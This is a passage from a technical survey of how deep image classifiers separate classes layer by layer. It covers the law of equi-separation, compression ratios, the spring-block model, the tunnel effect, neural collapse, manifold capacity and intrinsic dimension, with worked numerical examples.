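where D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw images and ρ is a constant below 1. They call this the law of equi-separation.

One of the 20-layer networks had ρ = 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness, D. At that rate, D halves every 3.45 layers (ln 2 / ln(1/0.818)), and about 2% of the original fuzziness is left after the 19 hidden layers (0.818¹⁹).

Training produces this pattern. In an untrained network, D may even rise with depth. The layers near the input learn to reduce D first, and the later layers then catch up. In a 20-layer network trained for 600 epochs (passes through the data), the straight line had appeared by epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996, but the fuzziness of the last hidden layer settled only after epoch 400.

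If ρ stayed the same, adding layers would always improve the final separation. But ρ can rise with depth because very deep networks are harder to optimise, and the 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness D than the 8-layer ones. The depth with the lowest final D increased with the difficulty of the dataset, from 6 layers for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

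He and Su found the law when class sizes were unequal and, less exactly, in convolutional networks. In residual networks (ResNets), it held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it was less clear in an 18-layer ResNet. It held only roughly on test images. The law also seems to need batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each unit's activity during training. Without this step, the networks were hard to train and usually showed no clear law.

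He and Su tried five or seven learning rates for each network and kept the one that gave the best fit to the law, so the near-perfect correlations show that training can produce equal steps, but not how often it does. The correlation can also be close to −1 even when the steps are unequal. Over the 20 points of a 20-layer network, it would be −0.997 if the drop in log D grew steadily from 0.73 times the average in the first layer to 1.27 times the average in the last.

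He and Su argue that equal steps may be desirable because they make the network's total reduction in D more stable when the weights are disturbed. The total reduction is the product of the reductions in each layer. Two layers that each multiply D by 0.5 leave 0.25 of it, and so do two layers with factors of 0.25 and 1. If a disturbance adds a small amount ε to every factor, the total changes by ε in the equal case and by 1.25ε in the unequal one. Equal factors always minimise this change, but this assumes that the disturbance is the same size in every layer, which He and Su consider improbable.

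### A proof for linear networks, with a different measure

A constant factor per layer also appeared in the linear networks discussed earlier, where it governed the strength of each mode. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, prove a corresponding result for class separation. They measure it by the compression ratio

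C = Tr(SSw) / Tr(SSb)

which divides the total within-class variance by the total between-class variance.

The proof assumes classes of equal size and input vectors that are nearly perpendicular and of nearly unit length. It also assumes that the trained matrices together form the smallest map that fits the labels, that neighbouring matrices contribute equally to that map, and that directions unrelated to the classes all have about the same small gain ε. Gradient descent with tiny steps gives the matrices these properties if the inputs are exactly perpendicular and have as many dimensions as there are examples, the starting matrices are rotations scaled by ε, and training reaches a global optimum.

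The rate then follows from a short calculation. The mean of n perpendicular unit vectors has length 1/√n, and the network must map it to a target of length 1, so its L matrices together have to stretch the class directions by √n. Each matrix contributes an equal factor of n^(1/2L). Meanwhile, each hidden layer multiplies within-class differences by ε. Variances scale as the square of lengths, so each layer multiplies C by roughly

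ε² / n^(1/L)

With ten examples per class, six matrices and ε = 0.3, the factor is 0.06. This is far stronger compression than the 0.818 in the 20-layer ReLU network, although the two measures differ. Wang and colleagues trained such linear networks on three classes of ten examples each, and C declined geometrically within the predicted bounds. Compression is faster when the starting weights are smaller, as expected of rich learning.

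This result does not prove He and Su's law. When the inputs are exactly perpendicular and of equal length, every difference between two images of the same class is perpendicular to every difference between class means. D is therefore already zero for the raw inputs, and no layer can lower it. The layers can lower C, which starts at 13.5 for three classes of ten images each.

D and C can respond differently to the same layer. Suppose the class means differ only along one axis, with a between-class variance of 1, and the within-class variance is 0.1 along this axis and 10 along a second, irrelevant axis. Then D is 0.1 and C is 10.1. A linear layer that deletes the irrelevant axis lowers C to 0.1 but leaves D unchanged. He and Su note that linear maps leave D roughly unchanged in general, and conclude that the activation function is crucial to their law.

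Linear theory can still describe part of a nonlinear network. Wang and colleagues trained two 8-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLU throughout and one with three ReLU layers followed by five linear layers. In both, a linear readout of an early layer could classify the training images almost perfectly, and C kept falling in the later layers. Linear layers are therefore enough to compress the classes once they are linearly separable.

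Linear layers could not have replaced the early layers. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the best flat boundary that keeps every image of the target class on one side, then count the images from other classes that remain on that side. They prove that a linear map that loses no dimensions never changes this count, while an activation function can lower or raise it. The linear map still matters because it determines which images the activation function moves.

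### When the layers take unequal shares

Equal separation is one of several regimes. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025) plot the logarithm of C against layer number and call the result a load curve. A straight load curve means all layers contribute equally. If the curve starts flat and then steepens, the deep layers do most of the separation, and if it starts steep and then flattens, the shallow layers do. In the ReLU networks they checked, He and Su's measure gave similar curves, but in linear networks it barely distinguished the layers.

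They trained networks with seven hidden layers of 100 units on 2,560 MNIST digits, with batch normalisation. The activation function was leaky ReLU, and they varied its slope for negative inputs in six steps from 1 (a linear network) to 0 (ordinary ReLU). For each slope they also varied the amount of noise in training, using four different sources:

- **Data noise:** they replaced a fraction of the labels at random and added noise to the pixels.
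- **Learning rate:** larger steps make the path of training more erratic.
- **Dropout:** training switches off a random fraction of the units at each step.
- **Batch size:** averaging the gradient over fewer images makes it noisier.

All four sources showed the same pattern. With a strongly nonlinear activation function and little noise, most of the separation happened in the deep layers. More noise spread the separation more evenly across layers, and still more moved most of it to the shallow layers. Making the activation function more linear had a similar effect to adding noise. Networks that obey He and Su's law therefore fall between these extremes, which fits with He and Su's need to select the learning rate.

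The same trade-off appeared in convolutional networks and on Fashion-MNIST, although larger training sets sometimes produced wavy load curves that fit none of these descriptions. Very deep networks could also contain layers that contributed nothing. In one 20-layer network, separation stopped improving and worsened slightly between layers 14 and 18. Shi and colleagues removed everything after layer 13 and trained a new readout, and the shortened network reached a test accuracy of 89.6%. Retraining the whole shortened network raised the accuracy only to 90.1%.

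### A chain of springs and blocks

Shi and colleagues explain these curves by comparing a network to a row of blocks on a rough surface, joined by springs. The left end of the chain is fixed, and the right end is pulled to a distance y, which represents the targets. Each block represents a hidden layer, and the extension of the spring to its left represents the separation that layer adds. The last spring, between the final block and the target, represents the readout.

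Without friction, a block comes to rest when the springs on its two sides pull equally hard, so all the springs extend by the same amount. With friction μ, a block moving to the right stops earlier, when the pull from the right exceeds the pull from the left by μ. If the springs have stiffness k, each one ends up μ/k longer than its left neighbour.

Suppose a chain has seven blocks and eight springs, with a total extension of 8, spring stiffness k = 1 and friction μ = 0.2. The average extension is still 1, but the individual extensions rise from 0.3 to 1.7 in steps of 0.2. Friction absorbs part of the pull at each block, so little of it reaches the fixed end. This corresponds to a nonlinearity in a network that weakens the training signal as it travels back from the output, so the shallow layers have less to learn from. If μ were 0.3, the first block would not move at all, much as early layers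 can stay near their random starting weights.

Noise shakes the blocks in both directions. Under strong shaking, a block moves right about half the time, against a friction of μ→, and left half the time, against a friction of μ←. On average the two partly cancel, leaving an effective friction of

(μ→ − μ←) / 2

If friction is the same in both directions, the effective friction is zero and the springs end up equally extended. If leftward friction is larger, the effective friction is negative and the springs near the fixed end extend the most.

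| Conditions | Spring 1 | Spring 4 | Spring 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Friction 0.2, no noise | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Friction 0.2 in both directions, strong noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Friction 0.2 rightward and 0.4 leftward, strong noise | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.65 |

Only the case with larger leftward friction can produce all three kinds of load curve as noise increases. Shi and colleagues justify the asymmetry by noting that noise accumulates as activity passes forward through a network, so the deepest layers have the noisiest gradients.

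The spring model is an analogy, not a derivation. It gives no rule for converting a leaky-ReLU slope into a friction coefficient, and Shi and colleagues chose the coefficients in their side-by-side comparison of networks and springs to make the curves look alike. The model's main achievement is to relate four kinds of noise and one kind of nonlinearity using very few quantities. It also suggests adding noise if the deep layers do too much of the class separation.

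### Do equal shares improve test accuracy?

Shi and colleagues tried this step on a convolutional network for MNIST. When they trained it without dropout, the deep layers dominated its load curve. Continuing the training with 5% dropout straightened the curve and raised test accuracy. Increasing dropout to 30% bent the curve the other way and lowered accuracy.

The sweeps gave similar results. In one example, learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 led to test accuracies of 91.9%, 92.5% and 90.0%, and the network trained at 0.001 had the straightest load curve. This comparison used a single run of each network, so the 0.6-point gap between the first two is weak evidence on its own. But the averages over ten runs followed the same pattern for all four noise sources.

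Shi and colleagues connect this to the elastic energy of the chain. With the numbers above, eight equally stretched springs store an energy of 4, while eight springs with extensions ranging from 0.3 to 1.7 store 4.84. An evenly stretched chain is therefore the most stable one for a given total extension. But the mechanics do not show that a network with a lower-energy chain makes fewer errors on new images.

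He and Su compared two ways of training a 20-layer network on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary training, each layer improved the separation of the classes by roughly the same factor, and test accuracy was 23.9%. Training the first ten layers while the last ten stayed frozen, and then the reverse, gave a less regular pattern and a test accuracy of 19.7%. Both networks classified every training image correctly. But freezing layers changes much more than how evenly the separation improves from layer to layer, so it could have lowered test accuracy for other reasons.

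The same problem affects the noise experiments. Moderate dropout often improves accuracy anyway, and the straighter load curve may be only a side effect. Equal shares and high accuracy also don't always occur together. When Shi and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the deep layers did slightly more of the separation in the most accurate networks, and He and Su found networks with good test accuracy that did not follow the law. A straight load curve looks like a useful sign that the noise level is about right, but showing that equal shares cause better accuracy would require an experiment that changes the shares directly while keeping the noise fixed.

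### The tunnel effect

The layers contribute less equally to separating the classes when separation is measured by accuracy instead of variance. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a separate linear readout, called a probe, on every layer of several image classifiers. Probe accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. They mark the start of this plateau where a probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and call the layers before that point the extractor and the layers after it the tunnel.

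| Network | Dataset | Layer where the tunnel starts |
|---|---|---|
| 13-layer fully connected network | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 (convolutional, 19 layers) | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 (residual, 34 layers) | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

The boundary is not always sharp. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 95% to 98% moves the boundary from layer 20 to layer 29.

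Inside the tunnel of VGG-19, the representations of images moved closer to their class means, and the means moved apart. The number of directions with appreciable variance fell to about the number of classes. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor. Training on more classes lengthened the extractor, but in VGG-19, training on more images with the same number of classes did not.

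The law of equal separation can hold even when half the layers seem to add nothing, because a constant factor per layer can by itself produce a tunnel in the accuracy curve. Suppose D starts at 4 and halves in every layer, and two classes are normally distributed as in the earlier example.

| Layer | D | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4 | 69.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 76.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 92.1% |
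| 4 | 0.25 | 97.7% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 99.997% |

By the 95% rule, the tunnel starts at layer 4, although layers 5 and 6 reduce D by the same factor as layers 1 and 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it stops reflecting the improvement. A probe accuracy curve that levels off therefore does not by itself show that a network has two kinds of layer. The drop in the number of directions is better evidence because it is not affected by this ceiling.

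A trained network can depend on its tunnel layers even when the task doesn't require them. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset these layers to their weights from before training, the network's accuracy fell sharply. But shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full one, provided they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

Compression makes a representation less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted probes to tell apart ten unseen classes from CIFAR-100. The probes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy dropped as the number of directions fell. Differences between two images of a frog do not help to label them both as frogs, but they may help with another task. DiCarlo and Cox's flattened surfaces would keep such differences, whereas the tunnel shrinks each class towards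 a point.

### How general is the tunnel?

CIFAR images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and the networks of Masarczyk and colleagues learned at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of networks, 64 in all, with 8,604 probes. They measured a tunnel's strength on datasets the networks had not been trained on, dividing the probe accuracy of the last hidden layer by that of the best layer. This ratio, averaged over eight datasets, was below 80% in 39 networks, which were classed as having strong tunnels. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones and 4 had practically none.

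This measure can give a different layer from the 95% rule. In one network, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the original task did not reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14.

The variety of the training data had the largest influence on the tunnel. With 10,000 training images in total, increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding images per class had little effect. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised from 64% to 78% the share of accuracy that networks kept. Going from 11 to 17 layers in one family of networks lowered this share from 89% to 69%. Larger images also helped, though they raised this share only slightly.

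Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks that others had trained on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. Most had no tunnel, and two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. The team therefore proposes that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until no tunnel remains.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports the accuracy of probes on every layer of a 152-layer ResNet. Accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, while accuracy at telling 300 classes apart kept rising until the end of the network. The same layers can therefore be a tunnel for a coarse distinction and an extractor for a finer one.

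Studies disagree about whether tunnel layers learn anything specific to their task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. The extractor saved after the first task reached 92.5% accuracy on that task when combined with the tunnel saved after the second, compared with 92.0% with its original tunnel. They concluded that tunnels compress their input regardless of the task. Harun and colleagues repeated the swap with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on the first task fell from 64% to 38% with small images and from 74% to 54% with large ones, so these later layers had learned something specific to their classes.

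The two experiments differ in architecture, dataset and number of classes, so they do not show which difference matters. The number of classes is a plausible candidate. Five well-separated clusters may stay distinct under almost any compression, while 50 clusters tolerate less mismatch between extractor and tunnel. Repeating the swap in one architecture with 5, 10, 25 and 50 classes would test this.

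Where tunnels do exist, they can be used to save computation. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) measures class separation in every layer after each epoch and uses the results to simplify the network before training ends.

### Neural collapse as the end state

If training continues after the network has fitted every label, the last hidden layer often approaches a regular arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and called neural collapse. All training images of a class converge to nearly the same point, so both D and C approach zero. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K−1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, those of four form a regular tetrahedron, and with ten classes the angle between any two means is about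 96°.

A collapsed layer has a target alignment of exactly 1 for equally large classes, because its kernel is proportional to the target kernel, with one value for pairs from the same class and another for all other pairs. Its participation ratio is K − 1 for K classes, or 9 for ten classes, which is why the number of directions in a CIFAR-10 tunnel falls to around ten.

Equal separation can occur without neural collapse. It requires only that each layer contribute equally to separating the classes, so a network can meet it perfectly and still leave its classes widely scattered. Neural collapse depends on how much separation the layers achieve in total. In He and Su's 20-layer network, the layers were contributing equally by epoch 100, long before the last layer had finished contracting.

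Most theories of neural collapse treat the activities of the last hidden layer as if training could set them freely. These theories explain why the regular arrangement minimises the loss, but they leave out the inputs and all the earlier layers. Wang and colleagues' result for linear networks includes them. In their example, each layer multiplies C by 0.06, so C falls from 13.5 in the inputs to about 0.00001 in the fifth and last hidden layer. Collapse in such networks is just the accumulated compression from each layer, so deeper ones collapse further.

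A layer that has nearly collapsed is ideal for reading out the training labels but poor for almost anything else. Engineers who pretrain networks for reuse often add a few layers before the readout, called a projection head, and discard them afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 and heads of one to five layers. The representation before the head had collapsed less and transferred better to new tasks, as expected if each layer compresses the classes a little more.

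## Image classifiers: the shape and dimension of each class

Two layers with the same separation fuzziness and compression ratio can still differ in the shape of their class clouds. For example, one layer might spread each class over hundreds of directions and another over five. The shape affects how easily a linear readout can separate the classes, and it can change with depth in ways that a single separation score doesn't measure.

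### Target alignment in trained image networks

In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan (2022) measured target and input alignment in ten layers of a small ResNet. They trained 48 versions of it on CIFAR-10 for 5,000 epochs with a squared-error loss, varying the batch size, the optimiser settings, and whether they used residual connections and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). The analysis covers the 36 versions that classified more than 95% of the training images correctly.

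Target alignment was lowest in the first layer and highest in the last, and input alignment showed the opposite order. Both patterns held across the different versions, and target alignment rose with depth on both training and test images.

But the networks generalised very differently, with test accuracies from 58.2% to 94.7%. One had a target alignment of nearly 1 in its last two layers on the training images but a test accuracy of only 75.2%. The correlation between target alignment and test accuracy depended on which images and layers Canatar and Pehlevan used.

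| Images used to measure target alignment | Correlation with test accuracy, last layer | Correlation with test accuracy, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Test images | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The average over layers was the better predictor in both rows. In the least accurate network, training moved the labels into the ten strongest directions of the last layer but barely improved the layer before it. Canatar and Pehlevan suggest that a network generalises well when it learns features of the target throughout its depth.

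The training recipe could also produce much of this correlation. Data augmentation correlated strongly with test accuracy (0.81) but weakly with the last layer's alignment on training images (0.16). Momentum, an optimiser setting that carries part of each step into the next, correlated at 0.94 with that alignment but only 0.45 with accuracy. A stricter test would keep the recipe the same and vary only the random starting weights.

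### Strong and weak directions

Kernel alignment combines all the directions of a layer into one number. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, kept the strong and weak directions apart. They put a layer's activities in a matrix with one row per example and computed its singular vectors uᵢ, which are perpendicular patterns over the examples, and their strengths σᵢ. If y is the list of labels, the alignment above a threshold τ is

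Σ (uᵢ·y)², summed over all i with σᵢ ≥ τ

In a well-aligned layer, the part of the label pattern that lies along directions of strength τ or more stays large as τ increases.

In one study, researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on two tasks, telling apart two classes of handwritten digits and predicting a position from CT scans. After training, each layer was better aligned with the targets than the one before. Before training, alignment fell from layer to layer, probably because each random layer loses some information about the inputs. The rise with depth therefore came from training rather than from the architecture.

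Strong directions matter because gradient descent fits them first. If a linear readout starts from zero and learns with step size η, the squared error along uᵢ is multiplied by (1 − ησᵢ²)^(2t) after t steps. With η = 0.02 and two directions of strengths 6 and 1, ten steps remove almost all the error along the strong direction but leave 67% of the error along the weak one. The readout then has 3% of its original error left if the strong direction accounts for 95% of the label's squared length, and 33% if it accounts for half.

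A representation can make classes linearly separable and still be hard to learn from. Imani and colleagues built features for CIFAR images from each image's distances to all the training images. A readout fitted to these features by exact least squares classified every training image correctly, but a readout trained by gradient descent had a high training error.

Alignment is also specific to the labels used in training. Imani and colleagues split ImageNet into 449 natural and 551 artificial classes and trained one ResNet-18 on each half. They measured how well the last four hidden layers aligned with pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Training on the matching half gave higher alignment, especially near the output. After further training on CIFAR-10's natural classes, the network first trained on natural images reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the other. On the artificial classes,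 the network first trained on artificial images reached 97.1%, compared with 95.7%.

When Imani and colleagues trained a network on digits with shuffled labels, the strongest directions in its last hidden layer still aligned with those labels. High target alignment on the training set therefore does not show whether a network has learned a general rule or memorised its examples.

### Manifold capacity

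Manifold capacity measures how well a layer would support any two-way grouping of its classes. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) describes a direct way to estimate it. The method gives each of P class clouds a random label of +1 or −1, shared by every image in the cloud. It then reduces the number of feature dimensions until a hyperplane can separate only about half of these random groupings. If n dimensions remain, the capacity is P/n. A layer that needs 500 dimensions for 100 classes has a capacity of 0.2, and one that needs only 250 has a capacity of 0.4.

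The upper limit on capacity is 2, a classical result for randomly placed points, and it applies when every class is a single point. If each class instead has M images scattered without regard to class, a readout has to treat every image as a separate point, and capacity falls to its lower limit of 2/M. With 50 images per class, that is 0.04.

Between these limits, capacity depends on the size and dimension of the clouds. Chou and colleagues give the approximation

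capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

R is a cloud's radius relative to its centre's distance from the origin, and D is the cloud's effective dimension. Both are calculated from the points in each cloud that constrain the separating hyperplane, averaged over many random groupings. D therefore differs from the participation ratio, which counts all variation whether or not it affects a linear readout.

| R | D | Approximate capacity |
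|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.10 |

When clouds are large, 1/R² is small and capacity is close to 1/D, so changing the radius R has little effect. Reducing R raises capacity more when clouds are smaller. The approximation fails for very small clouds because it grows without limit as R approaches zero, whereas the capacity of points is 2.

Correlations between the clouds matter too. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, solved the case in which every class is a sphere. For spheres of a given dimension, capacity depends only on the ratio

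r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ))

where a lower ratio means higher capacity. Here r sets the radius of the spheres, r₀ sets the distance of their centres from the origin, λ is the correlation between the axes of different spheres, and ψ is the correlation between their centres.

A centre correlation of 0.75 has the same effect as halving every centre's distance from the origin, because a direction that all the centres share doesn't help split them into random groups. An axis correlation of 0.75 has the opposite effect, equivalent to halving every radius, because a readout can ignore the same few directions for all the classes. If the two correlations are equal, their effects cancel exactly.

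Cohen, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, 2020) used an earlier form of this theory to compare trained and untrained image networks. Capacity increased along the layers of trained networks, and they traced the increase to the class clouds becoming smaller in radius, lower in dimension and less correlated.

The earlier method handled correlations by removing a few directions that the centres share. Wakhloo and colleagues compared both this method and their own formula with direct simulation on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels. The earlier method greatly overestimated capacity in the later layers, while their formula was much closer. Because capacity is usually highest in the later layers, estimates from the earlier method may exaggerate how steeply it rises at the end of a network.

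### Similar accuracy with different shapes

Capacity combines several properties, so networks with quite different clouds can have similar capacity. In the table above, the first and last rows have the same capacity, although the clouds in the last row are twice as large and have fewer dimensions. Similarly, the recurrent networks of Chou and colleagues ended with about the same capacity whatever the rank of their initial connections, but those that started with low-rank connections ended with larger, lower-dimensional clouds than those that started with high-rank ones.

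Rich learning can also trade a larger radius for a lower dimension. Chou and colleagues trained two-layer networks on artificial clouds and gradually increased the richness of training. At first, richer training reduced both radius and dimension. Beyond a certain point, dimension kept falling but the radius grew. By the formula, if R grows from 0.8 to 1 while D drops from 20 to 12, capacity increases from 0.13 to 0.17.

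Shape can also keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. In an 11-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off quickly, but Chou and colleagues identified at least four stages in the last layer's geometry:

1. The class clouds shrank.
2. They became more aligned with each other.
3. Their alignment fell again as the clouds moved apart.
4. The geometry stabilised, with a further small drop in the alignment of their centres.

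These differences affect performance on new classes. With richer training, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images kept improving, but the accuracy of a new linear readout for the classes of CIFAR-100 rose at first and then dropped sharply at the richest setting. The geometric reason for the drop differed between networks. The clouds of the new classes had grown in radius in the VGG network and in dimension in a ResNet-18.

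### Measuring intrinsic dimension

Unlike the effective dimension D, the intrinsic dimension of a cloud counts coordinates along its curved surface and involves no hyperplane. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours in a layer. Let μ be the second distance divided by the first. For points spread evenly over a d-dimensional cloud, μ has the density

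f(μ) = d · μ^(−(d+1)), for μ ≥ 1

The median of μ is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimensions, the second neighbour is therefore hardly further away than the first. TwoNN estimates d as the value that best fits the observed ratios.

Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each category's representations at successive layers of 14 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks were AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and VGG networks and ResNets of various depths. They used 500 images from each of seven categories and averaged the estimates across categories. In nearly all the networks, the dimension first increased with depth and then decreased. In the VGG networks and ResNets, it peaked at about 100 to 120, between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network.

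Training produced this hump. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimate stayed nearly flat from layer to layer. Training raised it in the intermediate layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer.

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 18, but it took about 200 principal components to capture 90% of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the image representations lie on curved surfaces despite their low dimension, and that networks may separate classes more by reducing their dimension than by flattening them. DiCarlo and Cox had proposed flattening as the goal of the visual system, so this result complicates the comparison between that system and deep networks.

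### Why the estimate rises at first

Ansuini and colleagues suspected that the early rise in dimension comes from strong input features unrelated to the labels. A small network trained on ordinary MNIST digits showed no rise, so they tried to create one by adding a random brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the data along one direction and lowered the estimated dimension of the inputs from about 13 to 3. The retrained network still classified about 98% of test images correctly, but the dimension of its representations now rose in the first layers before falling.

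A convolutional layer can remove a uniform change in brightness by using filters whose weights sum to zero. Once that dominant direction is gone, the estimator can detect the other variation. Photographs also vary in brightness and contrast, which would explain why large networks show the hump.

But this explanation implies that the estimate for the inputs is too low. Adding one random number to each image makes a finite sample look more like a line, but it cannot remove ten dimensions from the dataset. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), which studies the random hierarchy model, makes the same point about data with one greatly stretched coordinate. On the paper's artificial data, which do not have this problem, the measured dimension decreased steadily through the layers of convolutional networks.

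*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves a more general result. The usual components of a network are Lipschitz maps, which stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. Such maps can lower the dimension of the data, for example by flattening a surface into a line, but they can't raise it. The true intrinsic dimension therefore can't increase from one layer to the next, so the early rise must reflect some other property.

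Schulte and Rügamer suggest that this property is how evenly variance is spread across directions. They computed the entropy of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues, which is high when many directions have similar variance and low when a few dominate. Across the layers of convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models, this entropy rose and fell much as the estimated dimension did.

The spread of variance cannot fully explain the TwoNN estimates, though. Ansuini and colleagues generated normally distributed data with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16, and TwoNN gave an estimate roughly a hundred times higher than for the real layer. The eigenvalues were the same, so the estimate must also depend on the curved shape of the data. The number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance also had a similar profile in trained and untrained networks, while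 the TwoNN profile differed. Entropy weights the eigenvalues differently from that count, so comparing entropy before and after training would help test Schulte and Rügamer's explanation.

### How dimension can rise and fall while alignment keeps rising

The hump in dimension is compatible with a steady rise in target alignment. Dimension depends on how many directions the data vary in, whatever they represent, while target alignment depends on how much of the layer's variation matches the labels.

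A small example shows both patterns in one network. The inputs have ten independent features: brightness with variance 100, and a two-way label and eight irrelevant features with variance 1 each. The first layer removes the brightness, and each later layer multiplies the label's variance by nine. The table uses the participation ratio, which is easy to calculate and reflects the spread of variance.

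| Layer | Brightness variance | Label variance | Participation ratio | Target alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 81 | 1.2 | 1.00 |

Removing the brightness raises both the participation ratio and the target alignment, because brightness had masked the label and everything else. Amplifying the label then raises target alignment further but lowers the participation ratio by concentrating the variance in one direction. The inputs and the last layer have the same participation ratio because a single feature dominates each, an irrelevant one in the inputs and the label in the last layer.

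This example describes a whole dataset. Ansuini and colleagues also found that dimension rose and then fell through the layers of a VGG-16 network when they analysed all the images of 40 objects together. Within a single category the label is constant, so amplifying it cannot lower the dimension. But they measured a fall within categories too, so the later layers must also suppress some of the differences between images of the same class.

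### Dimension and accuracy

Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors. Using about 2,000 training images from all the ImageNet categories, Ansuini and colleagues estimated dimensions ranging from about 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet. Across the 14 networks, the estimated dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct class is not among the network's top five predictions. Within the ResNet family, the correlation was 0.99.

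Predicting test performance from training images alone could be useful when test data are scarce. But the more accurate networks were mostly deeper too, and depth could lower dimension and error independently of each other. More training also doesn't always reduce the dimension. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer's dimension fell at first and then slowly rose, without much overfitting.

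Stephenson and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by varying only the width of a ResNet-18, although they measured the effective dimension D. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels randomised. As the width increased, test accuracy improved, worsened and then improved again, a pattern known as double descent. The dimension of the test classes fell when accuracy improved and rose when it worsened, while their radius and the correlation of their centres changed in only one direction. This links dimension to accuracy more closely than a comparison of different architectures does.

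As the tunnel effect showed, a low dimension only helps with the classes the network has learned.

### When each image's class becomes readable

All these measures average over many images, but some images are much harder than others. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured difficulty for each image separately. In every layer, they found the training images most similar to a given image and took the most common class among them. The image's prediction depth is the first layer where this class matches the network's final prediction and still matches it in all later layers.

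Images with a small prediction depth also tended to be easy by other measures. The networks classified them more accurately and confidently, and learned them earlier in training.

A small prediction depth means that an image is already close to others that the network treats alike, but it does not show that a linear readout could separate the classes. In the XOR problem with a little noise around each corner, for example, a point's nearest neighbours come from its own corner and share its label. Their vote is therefore correct on the raw inputs, even though no linear readout can separate the classes there.

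### Where networks memorise wrong labels

Images with wrong labels are an extreme case of difficulty, since their features point to a different class from their label. Stephenson and colleagues used them to find where memorisation happens. In their main example, they trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels randomised, until it had fitted nearly all the training images. They then measured the capacity of each layer for three kinds of class cloud:

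- **Correctly labelled images**, which the network had learned under their true labels.
- **Relabelled images**, grouped by the random labels used in training.
- **The same relabelled images**, grouped by their true classes.

When test accuracy peaked, the network had not yet memorised the random labels. Capacity for the relabelled images stayed near the lower limit of 0.04 in every layer. But when Stephenson and colleagues grouped the same images by their true classes, capacity increased with depth. The network had learned features general enough to sort these images correctly, even though it was being trained on the wrong labels for them.

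By the end of training, capacity for the random labels rose abruptly in the last few layers, where their clouds became smaller and lower-dimensional. Capacity for the true classes had decreased in the same layers, so these layers were tangling classes that earlier layers had separated. The geometry of the early layers had hardly changed.

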